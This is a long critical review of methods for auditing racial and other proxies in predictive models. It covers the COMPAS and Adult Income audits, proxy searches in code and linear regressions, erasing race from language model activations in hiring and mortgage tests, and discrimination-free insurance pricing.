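For numerical features, predictability is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For categorical features, it is the kappa statistic, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If two groups are the same size, kappa equals 1 − 2 × the balanced error rate (BER), so a kappa of 0.62 for sex would mean a BER of 0.19. The conversion is only rough here because the data include about twice as many men as women.

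The two education features record the same thing, once as a category and once as a number, so each predicts the other perfectly. Obscuring either one changed 35% of the tree's predictions. Shuffling just one of them changed only 2% or 8%, depending on which was shuffled, because the tree could still use the other.

Marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household, such as husband) overlap less exactly, since an "unmarried" person may be divorced, widowed or never married. Obscuring gave them similar influences of 0.18 and 0.16, whereas shuffling made marital status the most important feature and relationship one of the least. When Datta and colleagues audited a different model, their measure of direct influence also separated the two, ranking marital status first, relationship third and sex ninth, although marital status and relationship are both proxies for sex.

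Race and sex show the pattern the audit was designed to find. Shuffling either one changed almost none of the predictions, but obscuring sex changed 13% and obscuring race changed 8%. Sex is easy to predict partly because the relationship column includes "husband" and "wife". A newer test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) also flags these values as proxies.

Predictability depends only on the data, while influence also depends on the model, so the two can differ widely. Sex is much easier to predict than race, but it would have no influence on a model that used neither sex nor its proxies. If a lender decided each loan by a coin flip and recorded the result, the other features would not predict the flip, but it would determine every decision.

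The table's examples of features that are hard to predict but influential are less convincing. Removing capital loss changed 29% of the predictions, but it should have had little effect, because the other features barely predict capital loss and shuffling it changed only 2% of the predictions. Removing the survey weight, an estimate of how many Americans each respondent represents, changed 17% of the predictions, more than removing sex or race did, even though the weight has little to do with income.

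A likely cause is that the procedure gives small groups as much weight as large ones. To remove a numerical feature, it sorts the values into bins and takes medians across the bins, so a bin of ten people counts as much as a bin of ten thousand. Capital gains and capital losses are each zero for more than 90% of people in the data. Nearly all the bins therefore contain only the few people with nonzero values, and the medians can make ordinary records look like theirs. The rule for choosing the bin width also fails, giving a width of zero because the middle half of the values are all zero.

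The accuracy figures support this. About 76% of people in the data earned $50,000 or less, so predicting a high income for a random 24% of people would be right about 64% of the time. Once capital gain was removed, the tree was right only 55% of the time, which suggests that the altered records made it predict high incomes for many more people than before. Part of capital gain's influence of 0.44 is therefore probably an artefact. The result for sex is more credible because both groups are large.

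The ranking also depended on the model. Race had little influence on any of the three models, while age had a large influence on the support vector machine and the neural network but much less on the tree. The neural network's ranking also changed with the measure used. Capital gain, capital loss, working hours and native country ranked above occupation and marital status by accuracy, but below them by consistency.

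### German Credit and chemistry

The German Credit audit, with a test set of only about 333 people, was the one in which accuracy was too noisy to rank the features. When Adler and colleagues measured consistency instead, the top three features for all three models were loan size, checking account status and number of existing loans. A credit model could plausibly use these features, but agreement between the models doesn't show that the audit measured their influence correctly.

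The Dark Reaction data describe 3,955 attempts to make compounds with organic and inorganic parts, and the models predicted whether each attempt produced a crystal. The researchers could check this audit against known chemistry. The top features differed between the three models, but all three lists included two measures of electronegativity, which describes how strongly atoms attract electrons. Earlier work had found that these measures distinguish the chemical systems in the data. Related atomic properties also ranked highly for the support vector machine and the neural network, as proxies should. Columns with the same value in every row correctly ranked last.

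### The comparison with a direct audit

To check the audit more generally, the researchers compared its rankings with those of a direct audit. They trained a large decision tree to reproduce each model's predictions, then scored each feature by how many records passed through a split on that feature.

They combined the rankings for the Adult, German Credit and Dark Reaction data and found a rank correlation of 0.263 between the indirect and direct audits (95% confidence interval 0.128 to 0.387), where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. They concluded that the indirect audit "closely matches a direct influence audit overall", which is too strong for such a low correlation. A close match wouldn't be good news anyway, because an indirect audit should disagree with a direct one wherever there are proxies.

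Even the weak correlation may be an artefact of combining the three datasets, which have 14, 20 and 273 features. If the researchers pooled the raw ranks, as their description suggests, every feature in the two small datasets would have a rank between 1 and 20 in both audits, while most of the 273 Dark Reaction features would have much higher numbers. Even if the two audits' rankings were unrelated within each dataset, the expected correlation would be about 0.26, almost exactly what the researchers found.

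The 2016 conference version used data on 38,624 released prisoners instead of the chemistry data and reported a correlation of 0.413. With those datasets, pooling would account for only about 0.13, so some of the agreement may be real, but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.115 to 0.658.

The researchers also compared their rankings with those from feature selection, which looks for the features most useful for training a new model. The two sets of rankings were weakly correlated on both the Adult and German Credit data. The researchers did not find this surprising, since a feature that would help a new model may have no influence on the existing one.

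### Imitating COMPAS

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) and keeps its formula secret. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published the scores and criminal records of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida. Johndrow and Lum adjusted records from this data. ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants.

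Adler and colleagues had COMPAS scores but not the full set of inputs, and they couldn't run COMPAS on altered records to see whether the scores changed. They therefore trained a decision tree and a support vector machine to predict whether COMPAS had labelled each person low, medium or high risk, and audited those models instead. Their data covered 6,172 people and ten features: race, sex, age, an age category, the number of prior offences, three counts of juvenile records, and the description and degree of the current charge.

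Both imitations of COMPAS, a decision tree and a support vector machine, matched its label for 63% of people. Age and juvenile records had a large influence on both, while sex, the age category and the degree of the charge had very little. But removing race lowered the tree's accuracy by 0.24 and the support vector machine's by only 0.06. Since the two models were equally accurate, their accuracy is no reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

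A model that matches COMPAS only 63% of the time also imitates it poorly. COMPAS labelled about 55% of these people low risk, so a model that always answered "low" would have done nearly as well.

After race was removed, the tree's accuracy was only 39%, whereas drawing labels at random in the same proportions as COMPAS's own would be right about 41% of the time. Obscuring is supposed to preserve people's ranks within their racial group, and age and criminal record help to predict the COMPAS label even among people of the same race, so the tree should still have beaten random guessing. The procedure seems to have destroyed much more than racial information.

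Small groups may again be the cause. The 6,172 people include only 11 Native Americans, so a random third of the data would contain about four. If the smallest group sets the number of ranks, as in Feldman and colleagues' method, every numerical feature would have kept only about four different values. An auditor could avoid this by merging very small groups or leaving them out, and should report doing so.

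The larger limitation is that both imitations took race as an input. According to ProPublica, the COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, but it does ask about matters such as work and education, which the imitations lacked. If those answers differ between racial groups, an imitation can use race as a substitute for them. Race might then have a real indirect influence on COMPAS through the missing answers, but the audit can't show how large that influence is or which answers are responsible.

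Adler and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They present the exercise as a demonstration rather than a definitive account of COMPAS, and say that an audit of an imitation should prompt further investigation, especially if the imitation is much less accurate than the original. They argue that measuring indirect influence reduces the problem, because the audit can detect information about race even if COMPAS and the imitation use different proxies. That helps only if COMPAS and the imitation depend on this information to a similar extent, and the two imitations' dependence on it differed by a factor of four.

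### Auditing individual rules

An influence score doesn't show which people are affected by race. To find out, Adler and colleagues used an algorithm called CN2 to imitate COMPAS with a list of if–then rules. It produced 69 rules that matched the COMPAS label 75% of the time. Race appeared in 36 of them.

A rule may mention race without depending on it, or depend on race through other features without mentioning it. The researchers therefore wrote many versions of each rule, replacing some or all of its features with versions in which they had obscured race. Each version received two scores. The influence score adds up the influence of race through every feature that remains in its original form. The quality score is

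quality = (correct + 1) / (total + k)

where "total" is the number of people the rule applies to, "correct" is how many of them it labels correctly, and k is the number of possible labels. The researchers then chose the version with the least influence among those whose quality was within a tolerance ε of the original's.

The first audit used the numbered records, where the single rule "A is at least 3,001" separated the classes perfectly. Obscuring the constant feature left the rule's quality at 1.0. Obscuring A lowered it to 0.5 and obscuring B to 0.56, so the audit correctly showed that the rule depended on the information A and B share.

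The COMPAS rules gave these results:

| | Rules that include race | Rules with some possible racial influence |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 18 | 50 |
| ε = 0.1 | 17 | 39 |

With the stricter tolerance, half of the 36 rules that originally mentioned race did not need it. However, race may still have influenced 32 rules that did not include it, through features such as age or prior offences, and counting only the rules that mention race would have missed these.

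One rule, with a quality of 0.99, labelled people low-risk if they were 50 or over, had at most three prior offences, were not African-American and faced neither of two particular charges. Of the 1,521 versions of this rule, 162 had no racial influence, and all of those had a quality of 0.33, which the researchers consider equivalent to guessing among three labels. They conclude that the imitation treats some people differently because of race.

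But the formula also gives 0.33 for a rule that applies to nobody, since (0 + 1) / (0 + 3) = ⅓. Guessing would be unlikely to give all 162 versions exactly this quality. Obscuring race may have given everyone the same value in the race column, so that no one met the condition "not African-American". The low quality would then mean only that the altered rule applied to nobody.

Another rule included race but may not have needed it. The original version labelled White men over 45 with up to 15 prior offences as low-risk, except those charged with one kind of theft, and had a quality of 0.69. When the researchers obscured race in every feature, the quality rose to 0.82. But the new version also lowered the limit on prior offences from 15 to five. People with fewer offences are more likely to have a low score, so the comparison is partly between different groups of people.

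The rule with the most racial influence gave a medium-risk label to people with at least one juvenile record who were not African-American, Hispanic or "other". Adler and colleagues say it applies to people between 25 and 45, but the rule as printed excludes that age group. They also infer that it denies the medium-risk label to similar African-American and Hispanic defendants, which doesn't follow, because another rule could give them that label.

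All of these influence scores depend on the decision tree's estimates being right. With the support vector machine's estimates, the scores could be quite different.

### Other analyses of the COMPAS scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula behind COMPAS, which uses 137 variables from a questionnaire. They had most of the criminal history items listed in the score's documentation, but none of the 22 items about work, education and substance abuse. They estimated how much age contributed to each score, subtracted it, and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input.

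Including race made imitations of COMPAS only slightly more accurate. For the general risk score, the best model's typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. Because the imitations fit almost as well without race, an accurate one that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS does. Rudin and colleagues suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

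Race could still have a large indirect influence on COMPAS scores. Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger than White defendants, and the groups also differ in criminal history. If COMPAS responds to age and criminal history, its scores will partly follow race. Adler and colleagues' audit is meant to count that influence, while Rudin and colleagues set it aside.

Some later analyses used the recorded scores directly instead of an imitation of them. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) found that the scores depended on age and prior offences but hardly at all on sex or ethnicity. How well the scores matched actual reoffending did depend on race. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) aims to separate the direct effects of race, sex and age on the scores from their indirect effects through prior offences and the degree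 of the charge. That distinction is useful for an audit, but it requires a causal model of how these features affect one another, which the obscuring method does not need.

Stand-in models are still common in audits. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) audits logistic regressions trained on the Adult and COMPAS data to represent hiring software, with protected attributes among their inputs. Such an experiment can show that an audit detects a known bias, but not how much bias a company's real system has.

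### Problems with the benchmarks

The Adult data are a poor basis for conclusions about race and sex. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced them to a 1994 census survey and found that the $50,000 income cut-off was unusually high, at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore predict "under $50,000" for nearly all Black people and women and usually be right. A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women.

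When Ding and colleagues moved the income cut-off, the gaps between groups and the effects of methods for reducing them changed substantially. They also released larger census datasets as replacements and found that results varied widely between states. The influence of 0.08 for race might also have been quite different with a cut-off near the median income of $26,000.

ProPublica's file was meant to include only people who could be followed for two years, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it wrongly kept 998 people who had reoffended and whose follow-up was too short. This raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Adler and colleagues predicted COMPAS labels rather than reoffending, so the error did not corrupt their target, but it did change the sample, on which influence scores depend.

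More basic problems remain after the COMPAS file is corrected. Bao, Zhou and colleagues note in *It's COMPASlicated* that counts of past arrests reflect local policing. The race labels are also unreliable. The file treats Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity, and research on other criminal justice data found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they labelled Black. An audit that obscures race needs those labels, so errors in them would leave some racial information in the altered data. Bao and colleagues, who include Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the people who devised the audit, consider such data poorly suited to benchmarking. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, repeats advice not to demonstrate new methods on COMPAS data, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate about criminal justice.

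Researchers have been slow to move on from the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 uses of Adult and 30 of COMPAS in the studies it reviewed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) still describes most work as testing one dataset at a time, usually one of these three. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) lists contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes among their known flaws.

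The audit would be fairly easy to rerun on better data, since the researchers' code is public on PyPI as *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)*. Simson and colleagues have tested the obscuring step, which is Feldman and colleagues' method, more broadly as a way to train fairer models. They compared it with six other methods in 136 scenarios, each combining one of 44 datasets with a choice of protected attributes. No method was consistently best, and many changes in fairness or accuracy were 0.01 or smaller.

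They then looked for characteristics of the data that predicted how much each method would change the gap in error rates between groups, a common measure of unfairness. One such characteristic was how well the other features predicted the protected attribute. It mattered for all seven methods, although less for one that trains against an adversary. This result comes from a much wider range of data than Adler and colleagues used, and it supports the idea that predictability is worth measuring, but it doesn't test whether their influence scores are accurate.

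## Finding the input or computation that acts as the proxy

An influence score for race doesn't show which part of the model uses racial information. A lender needs to know this to fix the model or defend it. If auditors can read the model's code or formula, they can examine its parts one by one.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) sets two conditions for "proxy use". Some part of the model must produce a result associated with race, and changing that result must change the model's output. The part can be a single input, a test such as "is the ZIP code on this list?", or a longer calculation.

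### Four lending rules

Datta and colleagues compare four rules that a bank might use. As a numerical example, suppose 1,000 applicants are split equally among four ZIP codes, W1, W2, B1 and B2. Everyone in W1 and W2 is White, and everyone in B1 and B2 is Black. In each ZIP code, half of the applicants are keen to borrow and half have little interest in borrowing.

| Rule | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
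|---|---|---|
| Approve White applicants | 100% | 0% |
| Approve W1 and W2 | 100% | 0% |
| Approve W1 and B1 | 50% | 50% |
| Approve keen applicants in W1 and W2, and uninterested ones in B1 and B2 | 50% | 50% |

The last rule is a disguised form of redlining. The bank evens out its approval rates by offering loans to Black applicants who probably won't take them. The third rule has nothing to do with race but produces the same approval rates, so an auditor who measures only the association between race and approval can't tell the two rules apart. Comparing only the applicants who are keen to borrow would reveal the redlining, since the bank approves all the White ones and none of the Black ones, but the auditor would have to know to split applicants by how keen they are.

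Obscuring race would detect the disguised rule but might also flag the harmless one. This method moves 500 people into the other group's ZIP codes. Under the disguised rule, all 500 get a different decision, so race has an influence of 0.50. Under the harmless rule, if the auditor picks the new ZIP codes at random, about half of the 500 get a different decision, so race appears to have an influence of about 0.25.

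### Measuring association and influence

To measure association, Datta and colleagues divide the mutual information between a part's result, P, and race by the entropy of the two together:

association = I(P; race) / H(P, race)

The association is 0 if P and race are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The part's influence is measured by applying quantitative input influence to its output instead of to an input. This is the chance that the decision about a person would change if the part's output for that person were replaced with its output for a randomly chosen person. A part counts as a proxy if its association is at least ε and its influence is at least δ.

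In the disguised rule, the test "W1 or W2?" has an association of 1. A random swap changes the test's answer half the time, and each change reverses the decision, so its influence is 0.5. The harmless rule's test, "W1 or B1?", has the same influence but an association of 0.

The measure requires prediction in both directions. A full ZIP code determines race here, but race leaves two ZIP codes possible, so the association is 1 bit divided by 2 bits, or 0.5. Datta and colleagues chose a two-way measure because a large enough set of features will predict almost any protected attribute, so a one-way measure would flag most models. The two-way measure only reduces this problem, because with ε at 0.5 or lower, the ZIP code itself would count as a proxy in the harmless rule.

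### Why the definition depends on the code

Two programs can make identical decisions even though only one of them has proxy use under this definition. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based purely on inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- A model that uses race directly has proxy use.
- Replacing race with a perfect predictor of it doesn't change that.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
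- A model whose inputs are independent of race has no proxy use.

The earlier example of two yes/no features shows how these conflict. The answers to A and B always match for people in group 0 and always differ for people in group 1. Suppose a lender approves people in group 0 who answered yes to B and people in group 1 who answered no to B. This model uses race directly. The lender then replaces race with a check of whether A and B match. The check predicts race perfectly, so the new model should still count as using race. But the new model approves exactly the people who answered yes to A, and A is independent of race, so it shouldn't count as using race.

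Looking at the code resolves the conflict, because it shows that the version that checks for a match has proxy use while a version that simply reads A doesn't. But a dishonest developer could rewrite a program to hide a proxy, so Datta and colleagues assume that the company cooperates.

### Searching the code

The search needs the model's code and a sample of records that includes race. It works as follows:

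1. List every expression in the program, such as each test and branch of a decision tree. If an expression appears several times, consider every combination of its appearances.
2. Calculate each expression's result for everyone in the sample, and measure its association with race.
3. Swap results between randomly chosen pairs of people to estimate the expression's influence.
4. Report every expression that reaches both thresholds.

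A person then judges whether each reported use is acceptable. If it isn't, a repair algorithm replaces the expression, or one near it, with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree they had trained on the Adult Income data without sex as an input. The search identified the tree's first test, of relationship status, as a proxy for sex. The repair replaced a test of education lower in the tree with a constant. The relationship test stayed in the tree but had much less influence.

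Deleting an obvious proxy can result in a model that contains another. In a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues took marital status as the protected attribute, and relationship status was again a strong proxy. When they deleted that feature and retrained the tree, the new tree contained a complex proxy that combined age, sex and capital losses. Its association and influence were both 0.1. This supports Hellman's prediction that training will find a substitute for a forbidden feature.

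The researchers also inserted a decision tree that predicted students' alcohol use into random places in a tree that predicted their grades. The search found the inserted tree every time. This tested the software more than the idea, because they had already proved that the search finds every proxy their definition covers.

The results for the *Ricci* firefighters' exam are less convincing. The whole promotion rule had an association with race of 0.044, while its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Datta and colleagues conclude that each branch used race as a proxy and that the overall figure concealed this. (They write that no "non-minorities" qualified for lieutenant, but they must mean minorities.) With only 118 candidates, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

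The method also has trouble with large models. The number of expressions in a decision tree grows roughly in proportion to its size, but in a logistic regression any group of added terms counts as an expression, so each extra feature roughly doubles the number. Neural networks expressed as programs would be impractically large. The search can also miss weak proxies spread across a program when they are influential only in combination.

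### Proxies in linear models

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a way to avoid checking every combination of terms. A linear regression multiplies each input Xᵢ by a coefficient βᵢ and adds up the results. They define a component of the model as any sum that includes a fraction αᵢ, from 0 to 1, of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

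A component's association is its squared correlation with race, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

Allowing fractions matters because inputs that each have little or no association with race can combine into a perfect proxy. Suppose there are two equal groups, with race coded as +1 or −1, and N is random noise with variance 9. A model takes the inputs X₁ = race + N and X₂ = −N and outputs X₁ + 2X₂, which equals race − N. The first input and the output each have an association of only 0.1, and the second input has none. But the first term plus half of the second is X₁ + X₂, which equals race. This component has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.1.

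To find such components, Yeom and colleagues treat each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance. A smaller angle between two arrows means a higher correlation between the variables. Components with an association of at least ε therefore lie inside a cone around the arrow for race, or inside the opposite cone if the correlation is negative. The auditor looks for the longest, and therefore most influential, component in either cone.

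Finding the longest arrow is hard because the search can get stuck on one that is only longer than its neighbours. Yeom and colleagues therefore also solve an easier problem, which maximizes

α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the term βᵢXᵢ. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so this overestimates a component's influence. If even the overestimate is below the threshold, the model has no proxy. If it is above, there may or may not be one. The easier problem is a second-order cone program, which standard software can solve quickly, and the searches took less than a second.

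The researchers applied the method to Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They couldn't access the model, so they trained a linear regression to imitate it, using its eight inputs and data on 290,085 people. The proxies for race were weak. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.02, the highest influence was 0.23, and among those with an association of at least 0.05, it was below 0.01. The regression explained about 80% of the variation in the scores, so a proxy could still exist in the remaining 20%.

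The second model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic variables. The protected attribute was the difference between the Black and White shares of each community's population. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate but 0.65 with the model's predictions. One component, which combined 58 variables, had an influence of 0.34 and an association of 0.85 with the protected attribute, while no single input had an association above 0.73.

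Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output, because other terms cancelled most of its effect. Its influence could be this high partly because the inputs overlap, which can give them large coefficients with opposite signs.

### Correction functions

Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, score kinds of people instead of parts of a model. They consider how to change the mix of people in one group slightly so that the model's outputs for that group become more like its outputs for the other. If P₀(x) is the share of group 0 with features x, the adjusted share is

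P₀(x) × [1 + εf(x)]

where ε is a small number and f is the correction function. A positive f(x) means that group 0 needs more people with those features, and a negative one means that it needs fewer.

The best correction function is provably a weighted sum of two quantities, apart from a constant. One is the log odds that a person with features x belongs to group 0, estimated by a model that predicts group membership. The other is the audited model's prediction. An auditor therefore needs only these two models and doesn't have to estimate the probability of every combination of features. The formula covers two groups and a yes/no outcome, and assumes the audited model doesn't take race as an input.

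To test the method, the researchers trained one logistic regression to predict re-arrest and another to predict race, using the records of 5,278 Black and White defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data. The re-arrest model gave Black defendants an average score of 0.543, compared with 0.438 for White defendants. The correction function was lowest for Black men under 25 who had more than three prior offences and faced a felony charge. It varied greatly with the number of prior offences but hardly at all with the length of the jail stay, so the researchers suggest that the model may be using prior offences to discriminate.

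This doesn't prove that prior offences are a proxy. The function includes the model's own prediction, so it would also vary with a feature that the model used but was unrelated to race. If the auditor tries to match only the groups' outputs, not their features, the correction depends only on the model's prediction. The researchers' interpretation is still plausible, because Black defendants in the data had more prior offences on average.

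### Sharing information scores among features

Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, give every feature one score for accuracy and another for discrimination. They start with scores for sets of features. A set's accuracy score is the information about the outcome that would be lost by removing the set while keeping race and all the other features. Its discrimination score multiplies three quantities:

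- the information about the outcome that the set shares with race
- the mutual information between the set and race
- the same mutual information among people with the same outcome

If any of these is zero, the discrimination score is zero. The Shapley value then divides the scores among individual features. Two identical proxies split the credit equally, whereas obscuring gives each full credit.

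They calculated these scores for 5,334 Black and White defendants in the COMPAS data:

| Feature | Accuracy score (hundredths) | Discrimination score (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 |
| Length of stay | 1.83 | 2.31 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 |
| Sex | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| Degree of charge | 0.17 | 1.39 |

Each discrimination score is the product of three small numbers, so only the scores' relative sizes are meaningful. Age and prior offences have the highest scores. Training a classifier without either one reduced the difference between the groups' predictions more than leaving out any other feature.

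Like Feldman and colleagues' certificates, the scores describe the data, not a particular model. The method assumes that race affects the outcome only through the listed features. It also requires the probabilities of all combinations of features, which is practical here only because there are five features with two or three categories each.

The third quantity also involves a judgement about fairness. A feature scores zero if it is unrelated to race among people with the same outcome, even if it predicts race in the population as a whole. That makes sense if the recorded outcomes are accurate, but if they reflect past discrimination, the score could miss a harmful proxy.

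### Finding race inside a language model

A language model takes free text as input, so auditors have no fixed list of features to check. A name, a college or a turn of phrase may reveal race. Auditors with access to the model can instead examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. A probe is a predictor trained to guess a protected attribute from these activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers erase the information from the activations, let the model finish its calculation, and see whether its decisions change.

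In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used erasure to study hiring. They added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés, using either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). When given a description of the employer and an instruction not to discriminate, four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

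To find a direction for race in the activations, the researchers used a separate set of invented scenarios in which names signalled race. They calculated the average activations for Black and White people and took the difference. If v is an activation vector, u is the direction for race (with length 1) and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edited vector is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

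This gives every candidate the same neutral value along u. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and for every piece of text. In the college test and another with a highly selective employer, racial gaps in interview rates reached 7.6 percentage points before the edit and were typically below 2.5 points after it.

The college experiment is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it. The direction was learned from names in unrelated scenarios, so it is unlikely to represent prestige, which also differs between colleges. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal that they used race. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or gender was changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

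Erasure can also damage a model, so a fall in bias can be misleading. Nguyen and Tan (2025, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*) gave Gemma 2B, a small open model, invented college and job applications with names that suggested race. They searched for a part of the activations that, when swapped between two applicants, led to the same decision as swapping their names. The best one for admissions covered 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at one layer and gave the same decision 85% of the time.

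They then tried replacing the values in this part with their average across applicants, removing the part, and removing 500 random dimensions as a control. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, measures how much decisions vary by race for equally qualified applicants.

| | Admissions: bias | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
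| Race part averaged | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Race part removed | 2.6 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| Random part removed | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

In every case here, a bias score of zero means that the model rejected everyone, so it doesn't show that the intervention succeeded. Averaging gives more reliable evidence, because it reduced the bias while the acceptance rate stayed about the same. Where the model represented race also depended on the wording. When the admissions profiles were rewritten as bulleted lists, averaging the same part cut the acceptance rate by 37 percentage points.

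A model can treat two groups differently internally even when its decisions for them are equal. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction in language models' activations that represents a person's expertise. Moving the activations along this direction changes hiring rates. Candidates' positions along it differ by race and gender even where the hiring decisions show no direct difference. In Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage audit, differences also appeared in the explanations of the model with almost no gap in decisions. It gave more reasons for refusing the minority-tract version of an application, and the difference was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and minority group.

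Racial information can also be present in a model's activations without affecting its ordinary decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. Approval rates and the model's confidence were about the same for both, but the average difference between the activations for the two versions grew from layer to layer until just before the end of the network.

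The researchers then multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it back at the layers most sensitive to it, which reversed nearly all the decisions in some tests. Pushing White applicants' activations towards the Black average changed many more decisions than the reverse, though the opposite was true in another model, Qwen2.5. Adding such an exaggerated signal shows that racial information could change the model's decisions, but testing whether it normally does would require erasing it. There is still a risk, because retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters made it consistently biased.

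Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to trace the racial difference to specific concepts inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, but couldn't attribute the difference to particular features.

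## When a proxy also carries legitimate information

Income and credit history help predict both race and repayment. If a lender uses them, an audit will usually find that race influences its decisions, but this doesn't establish that the lender did anything wrong. Obscuring race can't show whether it did, because obscuring can alter legitimate information along with the racial signal, just as shuffling ZIP codes can alter information about flood risk.

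### Discrimination-free pricing

One statistical answer is that a feature is a proxy to the extent that its predictive value comes from revealing group membership. Hellman discusses a strict version by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz. Suppose the law bars life insurers from using genetic information, and an insurer's algorithm uses whether someone belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Belonging to the support group predicts claims only because its members tend to carry the gene. It is a proxy because it wouldn't improve the prediction if the insurer already knew who carried the gene.

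Most features are less clear-cut, and Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, offer a way to remove only the part of a feature's effect that comes from revealing the group. Let μ(x, d) be the expected loss on a person with permitted features x in group d. A model without race estimates the average loss among everyone with features x:

race-blind price = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

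P(d | x) is the probability of belonging to group d given the features. Nobody has to calculate this probability, because a model that predicts losses accurately takes it into account automatically. The corrected price replaces it with the group's overall share, P(d), which is the same for everyone:

corrected price = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

Suppose the hypothetical lender expects to lose 10% of the value of loans to group 0 and 5% of the value of loans to group 1, wherever the borrower lives. South is 80% group 0, so its race-blind price is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%. In North it is 6%. Each group makes up half of all applicants, so the corrected price is 7.5% in both ZIP codes. The corrected prices are equal because ZIP code affected the race-blind price only by being correlated with race.

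Now suppose that floods add 2 percentage points to the expected loss in South for both groups.

| | South | North | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, group 0 | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Expected loss, group 1 | 7% | 5% | 2 points |
| Race-blind price | 11% | 6% | 5 points |
| Corrected price | 9.5% | 7.5% | 2 points |

The corrected price keeps the 2 points for flood risk and removes the 3 points that came from race. An obscuring audit that counted changed prices would give both pricing rules an influence score of 0.30, because moving 300 of the 1,000 applicants to the other ZIP code would change their prices under either rule.

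Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with invented health insurance data. Women make up 85% of smokers but 30% of non-smokers, and they claim more often than men. A model without gender predicts 0.229 claims a year for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. The corrected figures are 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking came from gender. If smokers were mostly men, whose lower claims would partly hide the effect of smoking, the correction would instead increase the effect of smoking on prices.

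The corrected prices may not cover the insurer's costs. In the smoking example, they cover 110.77 claims, but the policyholders made 112. The insurer can close the gap by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the average instead of their actual share of 44.8%. A competitor could also undercut the corrected prices. In the flood example, it could charge people in North the race-blind 6% and leave the first lender with the riskier borrowers in South.

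Estimating μ(x, d) requires data on each person's race or gender, so a company must collect this information to avoid using it indirectly. It doesn't need to know a new applicant's group to calculate a price, so applicants who differ only by group get the same price. In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) reduce the amount of such data needed by training a neural network on records with and without the protected attribute. On synthetic data with many missing entries, their network greatly outperformed an ordinary one trained only on the complete records.

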